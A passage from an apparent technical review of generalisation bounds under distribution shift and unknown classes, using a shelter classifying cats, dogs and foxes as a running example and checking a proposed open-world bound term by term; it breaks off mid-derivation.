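A learner with no data from the target can assume that the target lies within a certain distance of the source and guard against the worst case within that distance. The change of measure already gives one such guarantee. If KL(P′‖P) is at most c, the target risk is at most R(ρ) + √(c/2). But the √(c/2) term is the same for every predictor, so training cannot reduce it. *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (Herceg and Antunes, 2026) makes the same criticism of earlier work on control and uses the Wasserstein distance instead, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

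Suppose the loss of hypothesis h changes by at most L(h) when an example moves by one unit. If the probability moves by an average distance of at most a, the risk of h rises by at most a × L(h). With probability at least 1 − δ, for all posteriors and all targets within distance a,

R′(ρ) ≤ E_ρ[r(h) + a L(h)] + √( 2E_ρ[σ(h)²] (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(n/δ)) / (n − 1) ).

Here σ(h) limits how much the loss of h varies, so the loss needs no upper limit. The extra term now depends on h. With a = 0.08, a hypothesis with an average loss of 1.0 and a sensitivity of 10 scores 1.8, while one with an average loss of 1.2 and a sensitivity of 5 scores 1.6. Training on the bound would favour the second, other things being equal.

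In the application by Herceg and Antunes, each hypothesis is a controller and each example is a series of random disturbances. The loss combines how far the system strays from its goal with how much effort the controller uses. They simulated an object with a position and a velocity for ten steps, and tested the controllers on disturbances whose mean had shifted. The ordinary PAC-Bayes bound was below the test loss for every size of training set. The robust bound, with a = 0.08, was always above it, and the controller trained on that bound had a lower test loss.

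The shift was not small, since a typical training disturbance had a length of about 0.09. However, Herceg and Antunes chose a test shift that lay within the radius. In practice, someone has to justify the radius from knowledge of the system, and the training data can't supply it.

The distance stays finite even when source and target don't overlap, but the method needs a loss that changes gradually. The 0–1 loss doesn't, because a change in an animal's weight from 5.999 kg to 6.001 kg can turn a correct answer into an error. The question of changed labels also doesn't arise in control problems, because an engineer who knows the system can calculate the loss from any disturbance. The equivalent of a new relation between inputs and labels would be a change in the system itself, which Herceg and Antunes leave for future work.

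For ordinary labelled data, *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) uses two terms of this kind. The first measures how far the inputs have moved. The second matches each target input with nearby source inputs and measures how much their labels differ. Many older bounds instead depend on how the source would have labelled the target's inputs. Chen and Xia show that this is undefined for inputs the source never produces, so the corresponding term can take any value. Their own label term is well defined, but estimating it requires labelled examples from both distributions. It can therefore be used to measure a shift once target labels exist, but not to certify a predictor before then.

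### Limiting how fast the distribution drifts

When the distribution moves gradually, the assumption can limit the size of each step. Suppose a shelter tests a fixed predictor on n independent arrivals, and the total variation distance between consecutive distributions is at most v. The distribution i steps back then differs from the next one by at most iv. With probability at least 1 − δ,

risk on the next animal ≤ average loss + v(n + 1)/2 + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

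This limits the risk at the next step, because v comes from outside the records. A larger n reduces the last term but increases the one before it, because older records are less relevant. With v = 0.0001 and δ = 0.05, the best n is about 530 animals, and the bound adds 0.08 to the average loss. Using 10,000 animals would add 0.51.

A drift budget limits the total movement instead of each step. Zaichyk (2025), in *Learning under Distributional Drift*, studies cases in which the learner causes part of the drift. For instance, a recommender system changes its users' tastes through what it shows them. The budget over T steps is

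C_T = Σ (d_t + α κ_t),

where d_t is the change from outside, κ_t the change due to the learner's own actions, and α a constant that weights the second. Both use the Fisher–Rao distance, which measures how easily statistics can tell neighbouring distributions apart. A learner that reacts to every passing fluctuation can keep κ_t large, so its own behaviour affects how predictable its future performance is.

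Zaichyk compares the performance observed along the stream with the risk of each predictor under the next distribution. The expected gap between the two averages is at most of the order of

1/√T + C_T/T.

The second term is the average movement per step, so a long stream doesn't remove it if the distribution keeps moving. Zaichyk also proves a matching lower bound for a family of simple cases, so no analysis could give a better rate in general.

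This result is not a PAC-Bayes bound and gives only a rate, but the test bound for data streams leads to a similar result with explicit constants. The current posterior's risk under the next distribution exceeds its risk under the present one by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions. The shelter had a certified average risk of 0.042 over 10,000 animals. If the distribution moves by an average of 0.01 per step, the limit on the average risk one step ahead is 0.052.

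That is again an average, so a complete change of distribution in a single step adds only 0.0001 to it over 10,000 steps. The learner also can't reliably check the budget from its records. Zaichyk proves that drift can change the one-step-ahead risk by an amount of order C_T/T without leaving a reliably detectable trace in the observed performance. Monitoring a fixed summary of the data never overstates the movement, so a high reading is a warning. It can understate the movement, however, so a low reading doesn't show that the distribution is stable.

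### Two worlds with the same data

Every method so far has relied on something that unlabelled target data can't supply. In 2010, Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved that this is unavoidable. Suppose the old town's scale shows only even numbers of grams and the new town's only odd numbers. In the old records, every animal above 6 kg is a dog and every lighter one is a cat. The same rule may hold in the new town, or the new town's heavy animals may all be large cats and its light ones all toy dogs.

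The shelter has the same labelled records and the same unlabelled weights in both worlds, so any learning algorithm behaves the same way in both. If its predictor errs on a fraction p of the new animals in the first world, it errs on 1 − p of them in the second. So even with more data of the same kind, no algorithm can guarantee a lower error rate in both worlds than the 50% achieved by tossing a coin.

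The two sets of weights may look almost identical on a histogram. Covariate shift also holds, because the towns have no weights in common at which the share of dogs could differ. The table shows the earlier bounds applied to a predictor that uses the 6 kg threshold.

| Method | What the shelter can compute | What it can't find out without labels |
|---|---|---|
| KL between the distributions | An infinite divergence | Nothing that matters, since the bound is vacuous in both worlds |
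| Germain and colleagues, 2013 | A disagreement of 0 | The joint-error term, which is 0 in the first world and 1 in the second |
| Germain and colleagues, 2016 | That all target examples lie outside the source's support | The highest risk on those examples |
| Reweighting | A smooth estimate of the ratio, close to 1 everywhere | Whether old records at nearby weights have the right labels |
| Wasserstein distance | That the inputs have moved by about a gram | Whether the labels have moved too |

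Ben-David and colleagues consider three common assumptions: the two input distributions are similar, covariate shift holds, and a single hypothesis in the class has low error on both source and target. They prove that learning can fail if either the first or the third is missing, even when the other two hold. The second world breaks the third assumption because any threshold that works in the old town fails in the new one.

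One labelled animal from the new town would be enough to distinguish these two worlds. Real shifts are less extreme, but a small labelled sample is still very useful. With 100 labelled animals from the new town and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality bounds an existing predictor's risk there by its average loss on those animals plus 0.122, however the distribution has changed. The shelter could also adapt the predictor to these animals, using the old posterior as the prior.

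### Letting the learner decline

If no target labels are available, the learner can at least refuse to make a promise when the inputs look too different. Adam Klivans, Konstantinos Stavropoulos and Arsen Vasilyan developed this idea in 2024 as testable learning with distribution shift. The learner receives labelled source data and unlabelled target data, and then either returns a predictor or declines. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, gives the standard definition. Two conditions must hold with probability at least 1 − δ:

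- If the learner accepts, the target error of its predictor is at most λ + opt + ε.
- If the source and target inputs have the same distribution, the learner accepts.

Here opt is the lowest source error of any hypothesis in the class, and ε is a margin chosen in advance. The joint error λ is the lowest sum of source and target errors that a single hypothesis can reach. The second condition rules out a learner that always declines.

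Suppose the old records contain few animals between 5 and 7 kg, so several thresholds fit the records almost equally well, but most of the new town's animals fall in that range. The thresholds then disagree about many of the new animals. The learner can detect this from the animals' weights alone and decline. It doesn't need a limit set in advance on how much the inputs may change.

However, the test can be slow. For linear classifiers in d dimensions, with normally distributed training inputs, the known algorithm takes time that grows as d to a power of roughly 1/ε². High accuracy is therefore impractical when d is large, even for this simple class.

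Stavropoulos proposes a stronger condition for accepting. For a predictor h, define

S(h) = the maximum over f of [ the rate at which h and f disagree on the target − the source error of f ],

where f ranges over all hypotheses in the class. The learner can estimate S(h) from the data it has. On the target, h can be wrong only where it disagrees with f or where f is wrong too. The target error of h is therefore at most S(h) plus the source and target errors of f. Choosing the f for which these two errors have the lowest sum gives

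target error of h ≤ S(h) + λ.

A learner that accepts only when S(h) is at most ε no longer needs the term opt. If nothing has changed between the towns and the best threshold has an error of 0.08, then λ is 0.16. Ignoring ε, the old condition guarantees an error of at most 0.24, and the new one guarantees at most 0.16. The result also holds for randomised predictors, so it applies to a Gibbs predictor drawn from a PAC-Bayes posterior.

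λ still depends on the target labels, and Stavropoulos notes that the learner generally can't estimate it without them. In the first of the two worlds λ is 0, and in the second it is 1. A learner that accepts in both has kept its promise both times, but in the second world the promise allows it to be wrong about every animal. Before relying on an acceptance, the shelter would need some other reason to believe that one threshold works well in both towns.

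## What can be guaranteed when unknown classes appear

One threshold might suit two towns, but a classifier that can only answer "cat" or "dog" will misclassify every fox, whatever its threshold. Foxes lie outside the support of the old records, so without further assumptions, the error they cause can be bounded only by how often they appear.

### Splitting the risk

Let p be the share of inputs in use that come from unknown classes. The risk in use is

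R_use = (1 − p) R_known + p R_unknown,

where R_known is the risk on cats and dogs and R_unknown is the risk on everything else. A PAC-Bayes bound B, computed from the shelter's records, limits R_known. The records contain no foxes, so R_unknown could be as high as 1, and the certificate is

R_use ≤ (1 − p)B + p.

With the earlier bound of 0.154 and 10% foxes, this gives 0.139 + 0.100, or about 0.239. The second term is exact for a predictor that can only answer "cat" or "dog", because it mislabels every fox. Adding the total variation distance between the old and new distributions (0.10) to the earlier bound instead would give a slightly looser bound of 0.254.

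The shelter doesn't know p either, but an upper limit on p is enough, because the certificate rises with p, from 0.162 at 1% foxes to 0.577 at 50%. The old records can't be used to set that limit. If a vet checks 300 new arrivals and finds no foxes, p is at most 1% with 95% confidence, as long as the share of foxes stays the same. The same 300 animals could also be used to test the predictor directly, with a margin of 0.071.

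For the certificate to hold, the proportions of cats and dogs, and the weights within each species, must also still follow the distribution that produced the records. This condition can easily fail, because whatever brings the foxes may change the cats and dogs too. If toy dogs rose from 10% to 40% of the cats and dogs when the foxes arrived, the known risk would be 0.436 and the risk in use 0.492, about twice the certified limit.

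To improve on the worst case for foxes, the predictor needs a third answer, "unknown". The PAC-Bayes theorem still applies, with a loss that counts rejecting a real dog as an error. If the predictor accepts at most a share η of the unknown inputs, then

R_use ≤ (1 − p)B + pη.

A predictor that rejects everything has η = 0 but B = 1. It is hard to make both small when every training example comes from a known class.

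### When rejection cannot be learned

Researchers call this problem out-of-distribution detection. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends a 2022 conference paper on when such detection can be learned. It defines a situation as a distribution of known inputs, a distribution of unknown inputs and a share p that sets how the two are mixed. The learner sees only known examples. Detection is learnable for a set of hypotheses and a set of situations if, as the number of examples grows, some algorithm's expected risk approaches the lowest risk that any of the hypotheses could reach, at a rate that holds for all the situations.

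They prove that this requires, for every share p,

lowest R_use = (1 − p) × lowest R_known + p × lowest R_unknown.

The right-hand side allows different hypotheses for known and unknown inputs, but the left-hand side requires the same one for both. The two sides are equal only if a single hypothesis can do as well as possible, or nearly so, on both kinds of input.

The condition fails when known and unknown inputs overlap. Suppose 20% of the shelter's cats and dogs weigh about 6 kg, and so do all foxes. The learner only has to decide whether to accept animals of that weight. The table shows the risk from wrong acceptances and rejections.

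| Decision about 6 kg animals | Risk with 1% foxes | Risk with 50% foxes |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0.010 | 0.500 |
| Reject | 0.198 | 0.100 |

The right decision depends on the share of foxes, but the training records are the same in both columns, so the learner must decide the same way in both. Its risk then exceeds the best possible by 0.400 in one column or by 0.188 in the other. A Gibbs predictor that sometimes accepts and sometimes rejects can reduce the larger excess only to 0.128, however many records of cats and dogs it trains on.

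Detection is therefore not learnable over all possible situations whenever the set of hypotheses leaves a real choice about what to reject. Fang and colleagues obtain a similar result for AUC, which measures how reliably a score ranks known inputs above unknown ones. AUC doesn't depend on p, so the unknown share is not the only obstacle.

Ruling out overlap is not enough either. Detection is still not learnable over all situations without overlap if the hypothesis class has finite VC dimension, each input is rejected by at least one hypothesis, and some hypothesis accepts infinitely many inputs. In ordinary supervised learning, a finite VC dimension makes learning possible.

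For fully connected neural networks, they prove that a suitable architecture exists if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. If the shelter's scale shows only 20 different weights, and no fox ever weighs the same as a cat or dog, the shelter can accept exactly the weights in its records. It then accepts no foxes, and with 1,000 records it can expect to reject at most 0.7% of new cats and dogs. The number of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images is also finite, but it is about 10^1888, so memorising the ones seen so far would be useless. With a single known class, the hypotheses must also include almost every possible way of dividing the inputs.

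Restricting the situations considered gives more useful positive results. If the known inputs can have only finitely many distributions, detection is learnable exactly when each of these distributions has a single hypothesis that is nearly optimal both for it and for every distribution of unknown inputs that might accompany it. The excess risk can then fall almost as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. Given suitable hypotheses, detection is also learnable when all inputs lie in a bounded region and known inputs are at least a minimum distance from unknown ones. Comparing each input with its nearest training examples works in that case.

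In a typical benchmark of this easier kind, a model trains on MNIST digits, and colour photographs serve as the unknown inputs. When the known classes come from CIFAR-10 and the unknown ones from CIFAR-100, the two sets of images are similar and may overlap. Fang and colleagues call the theory of such cases an open question.

### Which negative results change

These theorems require one learning rate for all situations. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call this uniform learnability and compare it with a weaker, non-uniform kind. A non-uniform learner must eventually stop, but the number of examples it needs can vary between situations, with no limit that covers them all. When it stops, its guarantee is as strong as a uniform learner's, but the shelter can't tell in advance how many records it will need.

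They study situations in which some rule separates known from unknown inputs perfectly. The table shows their results for general sets of such situations.

| Assumption | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | Impossible | Impossible |
| A distance of more than τ between known and unknown inputs | Possible | Possible if the known inputs fit in a region of limited size |
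| No overlap, and a smooth density for the known or the unknown inputs | Possible | Possible if the known inputs fit in a region of limited size |
| No overlap, and known inputs that occupy a convex region | Impossible in two or more dimensions | Impossible in two or more dimensions |
| The same, with a density for the known inputs | Possible | Impossible in two or more dimensions, even in a region of limited size |

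The negative result in the first row is stronger than the earlier one because it holds for any set of hypotheses. Suppose the cats' and dogs' weights are spread evenly from 2 to 12 kg, except for a gap one-millionth as wide as this range, and every fox's weight falls in the gap. With 1,000 records, the chance of noticing the gap is about one in a thousand, and if the learner takes more records, the gap can be made narrower. A learner that accepts most weights it hasn't seen will probably accept the foxes, and one that rejects most of them will also reject most new cats and dogs.

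Garov and Chaudhuri prove that no learner can guarantee an expected risk below p(1 − p) in all situations without overlap. If 10% of the animals are foxes (p = 0.1), this limit is 0.09, and accepting every animal already achieves 0.10. In a related example, each hypothesis accepts all numbers between 0 and 1 except one, and the VC dimension is 1. This example disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension suffices when a perfect rule exists.

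The positive results mostly come from simple algorithms. If unknown inputs are always more than a distance τ from known ones, the learner can accept everything within τ of a training example. It then never accepts an unknown input, and it rejects fewer known inputs as the examples fill the known region. If the known region is convex, the learner can accept every point in the convex hull of its training examples. But if nearly all the known inputs lie on the edge of a disc, the hull of any finite number of them misses almost all the others. Requiring the known inputs to have a probability density rules this out.

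A PAC-Bayes bound would work well with the minimum-distance assumption. The shelter could store half its records, restrict its prior to predictors that reject anything more than τ from every stored record, and then compute B on the other half. Because all these predictors reject every unknown input, η is 0 and the certificate is (1 − p)B, which is at most B whatever the share of foxes.

Someone still has to justify τ, which is impossible with weight alone because foxes weigh as much as many cats and small dogs. Additional measurements might separate foxes from cats and dogs, but they also make the known region harder to cover. If 20 intervals of length τ cover the range of one feature, ten features can require 20^10 cells, or about ten trillion. Real data usually occupy far fewer cells, but the worst-case theorem must hold even when they don't.

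Knowing p doesn't change what is learnable when a perfect rule exists. A learner designed for a share of 10% can keep both the known and the unknown risk at most ε by aiming for a combined risk of 0.1ε. But knowing p does matter when the inputs overlap. For example, a shelter that knew half its arrivals were foxes would reject the 6 kg animals.

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data have favourable properties, and because benchmarks don't test each detector on the unknown distribution that is worst for it. They propose studying average cases, as well as learners that receive a batch of unlabelled inputs after deployment.

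### Inventing the unknown data

A learner that has no examples of unknown classes can generate artificial ones. In *Learning Bounds for Open-Set Learning*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2021) used this idea to prove what they describe as the first generalisation bound for classifiers that must also recognise unknown classes. The learner scatters random points over the space of possible inputs, estimates where known examples are dense and labels the points elsewhere "unknown". It then trains on both the real and artificial data.

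For every hypothesis h, the difference between its risk in use and its suitably scaled loss on the combined data is at most

sampling error + p × D(h) + p × Λ.

D(h) is the largest difference, over all other hypotheses h′, between how often h disagrees with h′ on real unknown inputs and how often it does on artificial ones. Λ is the lowest sum of errors on real and artificial unknown inputs that a single hypothesis can reach. If the hypotheses include one that rejects everything, Λ is 0, and D(h) is at least the difference between h's error rates on the two kinds of input.

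That difference can be close to its maximum of 1. Suppose all foxes weigh between 6 and 8 kg, no cats or dogs do, and the artificial points cover 64 kg of weights that no cat or dog has, including this gap. A predictor that accepts animals in the gap but rejects all the other artificial points has an error of 3% on artificial unknowns and 100% on foxes. D(h) is then at least 0.97, so the term p × D(h) is nearly p. The learner can't compute D(h) without foxes, so a certificate would have to use its maximum, which gives no improvement on (1 − p)B + p.

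The 2021 paper avoids D(h) by further assuming that some available hypothesis separates known from unknown inputs perfectly, and that the learner can combine that hypothesis's rejections with any other hypothesis. A predictor that is best on the combined data is then also best on the real mixture. In the example, this predictor would reject the gap because some artificial points fall there.

Under these conditions, the excess risk of the trained predictor shrinks at a rate close to 1/√n, apart from a remainder that the learner can make small by choosing suitable settings. The result gives no explicit constants, and the number of examples needed may depend on the distribution, so it is an oracle bound rather than a certificate. Fang and colleagues list the case without the additional assumption as an open problem.

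The experiments suggest that the method's performance depends heavily on how closely the artificial data match the real unknown inputs. On a toy problem where the real unknown inputs were spread evenly, like the artificial data, accuracy approached 100% with 15,000 examples. With MNIST digits as the known classes, the method's F1 score, averaged over the classes, was 0.953 when the unknown images were random noise and 0.825 when they were handwritten letters. F1 combines missed and false detections and has a maximum of 1. The best of the four alternatives scored 0.859 on noise and 0.850 on letters.

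### Using unlabelled data that contain the unknowns

Unknown inputs can provide information before anyone labels them. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, assume a clean dataset with no unknown classes and an unlabelled dataset in which a known share p of the inputs comes from unknown classes. They guarantee that, with high probability, the detector finds a chosen proportion 1 − η of the unknown inputs.

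To see how such a guarantee is calculated, suppose a detector gives each animal an anomaly score and rejects those above a fixed threshold. It rejects 5% of the clean records, which contain only cats and dogs, and 14% of the new arrivals. Foxes make up 10% of the new arrivals, and the rest are cats and dogs. If the detector rejects these cats and dogs at the same 5% rate, they account for 0.9 × 5%, or 4.5 points of the 14%. The other 9.5 points must be foxes, so the detector rejects 95% of the foxes.

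This calculation divides by p, which magnifies any sampling error. With 10,000 animals in each dataset and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality allows an error of 0.014 in each rejection rate, so the guaranteed detection rate is only 69%. With a million animals in each dataset, it is 92%. Liu and colleagues note that their guarantee needs more data than ordinary bounds on average accuracy, because it depends on a small quantile of the unknown inputs' scores.

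The shelter can combine this guarantee with its PAC-Bayes bound. With 10,000 animals in each dataset, the detector wrongly rejects at most 6.4% of cats and dogs and accepts at most 31% of foxes. Adding the wrong rejections to B gives

0.9 × (0.154 + 0.064) + 0.1 × 0.31 = 0.227,

with 90% confidence, since either bound may fail with probability 5%. This is barely below the 0.239 for a predictor that can't reject anything. A million animals in each dataset would reduce the limit to 0.192.

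The method also needs an upper limit on p that is no lower than the true share. If the shelter assumed 9.5% foxes instead of 10%, it would calculate from the same rejection rates that the detector finds 99.7% of them. If it assumed 20%, it would calculate 50%, which is pessimistic but safe. Liu and colleagues hadn't found a way to estimate an upper limit that is guaranteed to exceed the true share, although they believed that one exists. This is difficult because foxes with the same scores as cats don't change the distribution of scores, so the shelter can't tell from the unlabelled data how many of them there are.

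The guarantee also assumes that the unknown inputs come from a fixed distribution. A detector that finds 92% of this year's foxes might miss every raccoon next year. Liu and colleagues say that if no such distribution exists, a guarantee of this kind makes no sense and safety has to rest on something else.

### Recognising inputs from other tasks

A class-incremental learner faces a similar problem among the classes it has already learned. If it studies cats and dogs and later cows and horses, a cow is an unknown input for the part of the model that knows only cats and dogs. Kim and colleagues use this to split the prediction into two parts:

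P(class j of task k | x) = P(class j | x, task k) × P(task k | x).

The analysis assumes that no two classes share an input. It writes the probability of a class as the probability of the class given its task (within-task prediction) times the probability of the task (task identification). With cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, this product becomes a sum. For example, if a model gives a cat a probability of 0.8 of belonging to the first task, and 0.9 of being a cat given that task, the losses are 0.22 and 0.11, which add up to 0.33. If the two losses are at most δ and ε, the total is at most δ + ε. Neither loss can exceed the total, so a good class-incremental model has to be good at both within-task prediction and task identification.

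Identifying the task is closely related to detecting foreign inputs. Suppose each task i has a detector that gives the probability dᵢ that an input belongs to it. If the detectors' losses on the input are δᵢ and the true task is k, dividing each dᵢ by their sum gives a task prediction with a loss of at most

e^(δₖ) × Σ (1 − e^(−δᵢ)).

For small losses, this is roughly the sum of the detectors' losses, so errors accumulate as the learner adds tasks.

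To cover the open world, Kim and colleagues add an "unknown" task. Its weight is the product of 1 − dᵢ over all detectors, where 1 − dᵢ is the probability detector i assigns to the input being foreign. The table shows the results when every detector assigns the same probability to its correct answer.

| Tasks learned | Each detector's probability for the right answer | Probability of the right task for a known animal | Probability of "unknown" for a fox |
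|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

With ten tasks, detectors that would be adequate for two almost never lead the model to reject a fox.

These inequalities relate the losses of an already trained model on one input. They contain neither a sample size nor a confidence level, so they are not generalisation bounds. To use them as a certificate, the shelter would need separate limits on the detectors' losses, including their losses on foxes. The decomposition therefore shows what a good open-world learner must achieve, but not whether a particular learner has achieved it. Kim and colleagues leave to future work how to set a rejection threshold and how to learn a new class from the few labels people would supply.

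A PAC-Bayes bound could supply part of what is missing. Counting errors instead of using cross-entropy keeps the loss bounded. The model is wrong only if it picks the wrong task or the wrong class within the right task, so its total error is at most the sum of the two error rates. If PAC-Bayes bounds limit the within-task error to 0.05 and the task error to 0.08, the total error on known classes is at most 0.13. The bound on the task error requires examples from all the tasks, which the learner would have to store. The shelter would still need a limit on η for foxes. The learnability theorems, the 2021 bound and this decomposition don't use PAC-Bayes, but Wang's 2025 inequality is an attempt to apply it to the open world.

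Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2023) prove in *Learnability and Algorithm for Continual Learning* that class-incremental learning is possible under certain conditions. Detection must be learnable for each task, which again requires one hypothesis to be nearly optimal for both known and unknown inputs. Learning a new task must not worsen the error bounds for old ones, the tasks must not overlap, and the hypotheses must be rich enough to make no errors. With T equally common tasks, the bound on the excess error is T times the single-task bound, so 1% per task becomes 10% for ten tasks. Kim and colleagues also explain that Pentina and Lampert's PAC-Bayes bound doesn't cover this setting, because it assumes that all tasks share the same labels and doesn't require the learner to identify which task an input belongs to.

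The accompanying algorithm, ROW, protects the parts of the network that earlier tasks use and trains each detector with stored examples from other tasks. Its accuracy averaged 73.7% over five series of image tasks, compared with 71.6% for the best of twelve alternatives. Accuracy on old tasks still fell by 7 to 10 points in the three series for which the paper reports forgetting, because the model had more classes to choose from. The stored examples come from known classes, so they don't show how well ROW would reject a class that nobody has labelled yet.

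Once a vet has labelled some foxes, fox is a known class, and the ordinary PAC-Bayes bound applies to the new labelled arrivals, with the old posterior as the prior. For the KL divergence to be finite, that posterior must already give some probability to hypotheses that can answer "fox". The learner therefore needs to start with spare labels for classes that are not yet known.

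## A proposed open-world bound, checked term by term

The results on unknown classes each cover one part of the open-world problem. In the October 2025 review, Wang proposes a single inequality, based on PAC-Bayes and information theory, to cover the whole problem. Wang gives no proof, and the inequality fails in simple examples. But each of its terms resembles something that can be proved, so the proposal can be repaired.

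### The proposal

Wang observes that most open-world systems rely on confidence thresholds, energy scores or stored examples, which often work well but have no guarantees. Ordinary generalisation bounds don't help, because they assume a fixed distribution and a fixed set of hypotheses, and new classes change both. Wang favours information theory because a few quantities can describe the whole open-world cycle. Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is, KL divergence measures how far new data lie from old data, and mutual information measures how much the learner retains. The mutual information I(A;B) is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of A and B and the distribution they would have if they were independent, so it is zero when knowing A doesn't help predict B.

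For a change of distribution, Wang proposes

R_test ≤ R_train + α KL(P_test‖P_train),

where α is a constant that reflects the model's sensitivity to shifts. The combined open-world bound is

R_open ≤ r_known + √( 2 I(Z; X_known) / n ) + γ KL(P_unknown‖P_known).

Here r_known is the empirical risk on known classes, Z is the model's internal representation of an input X, and γ is a weight. Wang also suggests certifying a model as safe to deploy when the divergence in the last term is below some limit ε.

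The review's citations also need checking. It credits the standard closed-world bound to a paper on error-correcting codes, and its reference list omits the bound for unknown classes that Fang and colleagues proved in 2021. As of December 2026, there seems to be no published reply to the proposal.

### A linear penalty is too small for small shifts

Suppose a predictor mislabels certain kinds of animal and gets all others right. In the old town these kinds make up 50% of arrivals, in the new town they make up 60%, and nothing else changes. The divergence is 0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8, or about 0.020. With α = 1, Wang's inequality allows the risk to rise by at most 0.020, but the risk rises by 0.1. The square-root form derived earlier, √(KL/2), allows a rise of up to 0.1003.

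With a larger constant α, the bound still fails when the increase in risk is small enough. If the risk rises from one half by a small amount Δ, the divergence is about 2Δ², so α has to be at least about 1/(2Δ), which grows without limit as Δ shrinks.

| Rise in risk | KL divergence | Smallest α that works | Rise allowed by the square-root form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0201 | 5 | 0.1003 |
| 0.01 | 0.00020 | 50 | 0.0100 |
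| 0.001 | 0.0000020 | 500 | 0.0010 |

The linear form holds if the constant 1/(8α) is added, as in the earlier derivation of the square root. With α = 1, the rise in the example is then at most 0.145.

Wang attributes the linear inequality to Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*. They study a learner that guards against every distribution within a small distance of its sample, measured by a chi-square divergence. The worst of these distributions raises the average loss by at most

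√( 2 × divergence × variance of the loss ),

and by exactly this amount if the losses vary enough. In the example, the chi-square divergence is 0.02 and the variance is 0.25, so the formula gives a rise of exactly 0.1. This result therefore supports a square root. It also covers only distributions made up of examples already in the sample, none of which can be a fox.

### The divergence from unknown to known data

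If the distributions in the last term of the combined bound include labels, unknown classes lie outside the known support, so the divergence is infinite and the bound is vacuous.

If the distributions cover only inputs, the divergence can be finite, but the bound can be false. Suppose weight perfectly separates the shelter's cats from its dogs, and foxes have the same distribution of weights as the cats and dogs together. The divergence is then zero, but a predictor that makes no errors on cats and dogs still mislabels every fox, so its risk is 0.10 if 10% of arrivals are foxes. For a fixed representation with finite I(Z;X), Wang's bound shrinks to zero as the number of records grows, so it eventually falls below that risk.

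Foxes heavier than any cat or dog would make the same divergence infinite, although they would be the easiest to detect. Wang's safety test is therefore most likely to allow deployment when the unknown animals are hardest to tell from the known ones. The term also leaves out the share of unknown inputs, so the penalty is the same whether foxes make up one in a million arrivals or half of them. And the learner can't estimate the divergence before any foxes arrive.

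Reversing the divergence gives a finite term. Wu, Manton and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Transfer Learning*, use the divergence from the training distribution to the one met in use. If a share p of inputs in use comes from unknown classes and the rest still follow the training distribution P, the distribution in use is P′ = (1 − p)P + pQ, where Q is the distribution of unknown inputs. Then

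KL(P‖P′) ≤ −ln(1 − p),

whatever the unknown classes look like. For 10% foxes this is 0.105, and the square-root form turns it into a rise in risk of at most 0.23. The limit is valid but looser than simply counting every fox as an error, which adds at most 0.10.

In this direction, the divergence is infinite if something in the training data never appears in use, such as when a branch stops taking dogs. Jose and Simeone (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Bounds on Transfer Generalization Gap Based on Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, avoid this by comparing each distribution with a mixture of the two. Their divergence stays finite even when the distributions don't overlap. For 10% foxes, the symmetric version of their bound allows a rise of 0.27 before counting any overfitting.

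### Information about the training set, not about inputs

The middle term of Wang's bound resembles a theorem by Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*. Let S be the training set and W the hypothesis or parameters that the learner chooses. If the n examples are i.i.d. and losses lie between 0 and 1, the expected gap between risk and empirical risk is at most

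√( I(S;W) / 2n ).

The review also states this result, but its margin is twice as large. When a learner chooses among 20 thresholds, its choice can contain at most ln 20, or about 3.0, of information about its records. With 1,000 records, the expected gap is therefore at most 0.039.

The theorem is closely related to PAC-Bayes. The average KL divergence of the posterior from any fixed prior is at least I(S;W), with equality when the prior is the average of all the posteriors the learner might have produced. Nobody can use that prior, because it depends on the unknown distribution. The theorem bounds the gap averaged over training sets, whereas a PAC-Bayes bound holds with a stated confidence for the training set at hand. An expected gap of 0.039 could mean a gap of 0.39 for one shelter in ten and no gap for the others. Xu and Raginsky also prove a high-probability version, but the number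 of examples it requires can grow in proportion to 1/δ instead of ln(1/δ).

The combined bound replaces I(S;W) with I(Z;X), the information that a representation carries about an input. With this change, the bound can fail even without unknown classes. Suppose half of the shelter's animals are dogs, and the shelter records weights so precisely that no two animals weigh the same. An encoder outputs 1 for the exact weight of each recorded dog and 0 for every other weight, and the predictor maps 1 to "dog" and 0 to "cat". The predictor makes no errors on the 1,000 records but labels every new animal a cat, so its risk is 0.5. Because Z has only two values, I(Z;X) is at most ln 2, and Wang's bound is at most 0.037.

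Information in representations is related to information in parameters, but the relation does not justify the replacement. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) cites an earlier result that the information in the weights limits the information in the representations. Wang's substitution therefore puts the smaller quantity into an upper bound, which is guaranteed to stay valid only if the new term is at least as large as the old one.

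I(Z;X) can also be far too large. If the encoder passes on the weight unchanged, and all weights are equally likely, a scale with 10,000 possible readings gives a middle term of 0.136 for 1,000 records. A scale with ten billion possible readings gives 0.215, even though the 6 kg rule would make essentially the same decisions with either scale.

### What can be proved about representations

In *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023) prove two bounds that do include a term for the information in a representation. They assume finitely many possible inputs and encoders, as on a digital computer.

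If the encoder does not depend on the training set, the gap between risk and empirical risk is, with high probability and apart from logarithmic factors, at most of order

√( (I(X;Z|Y) + 1) / n ).

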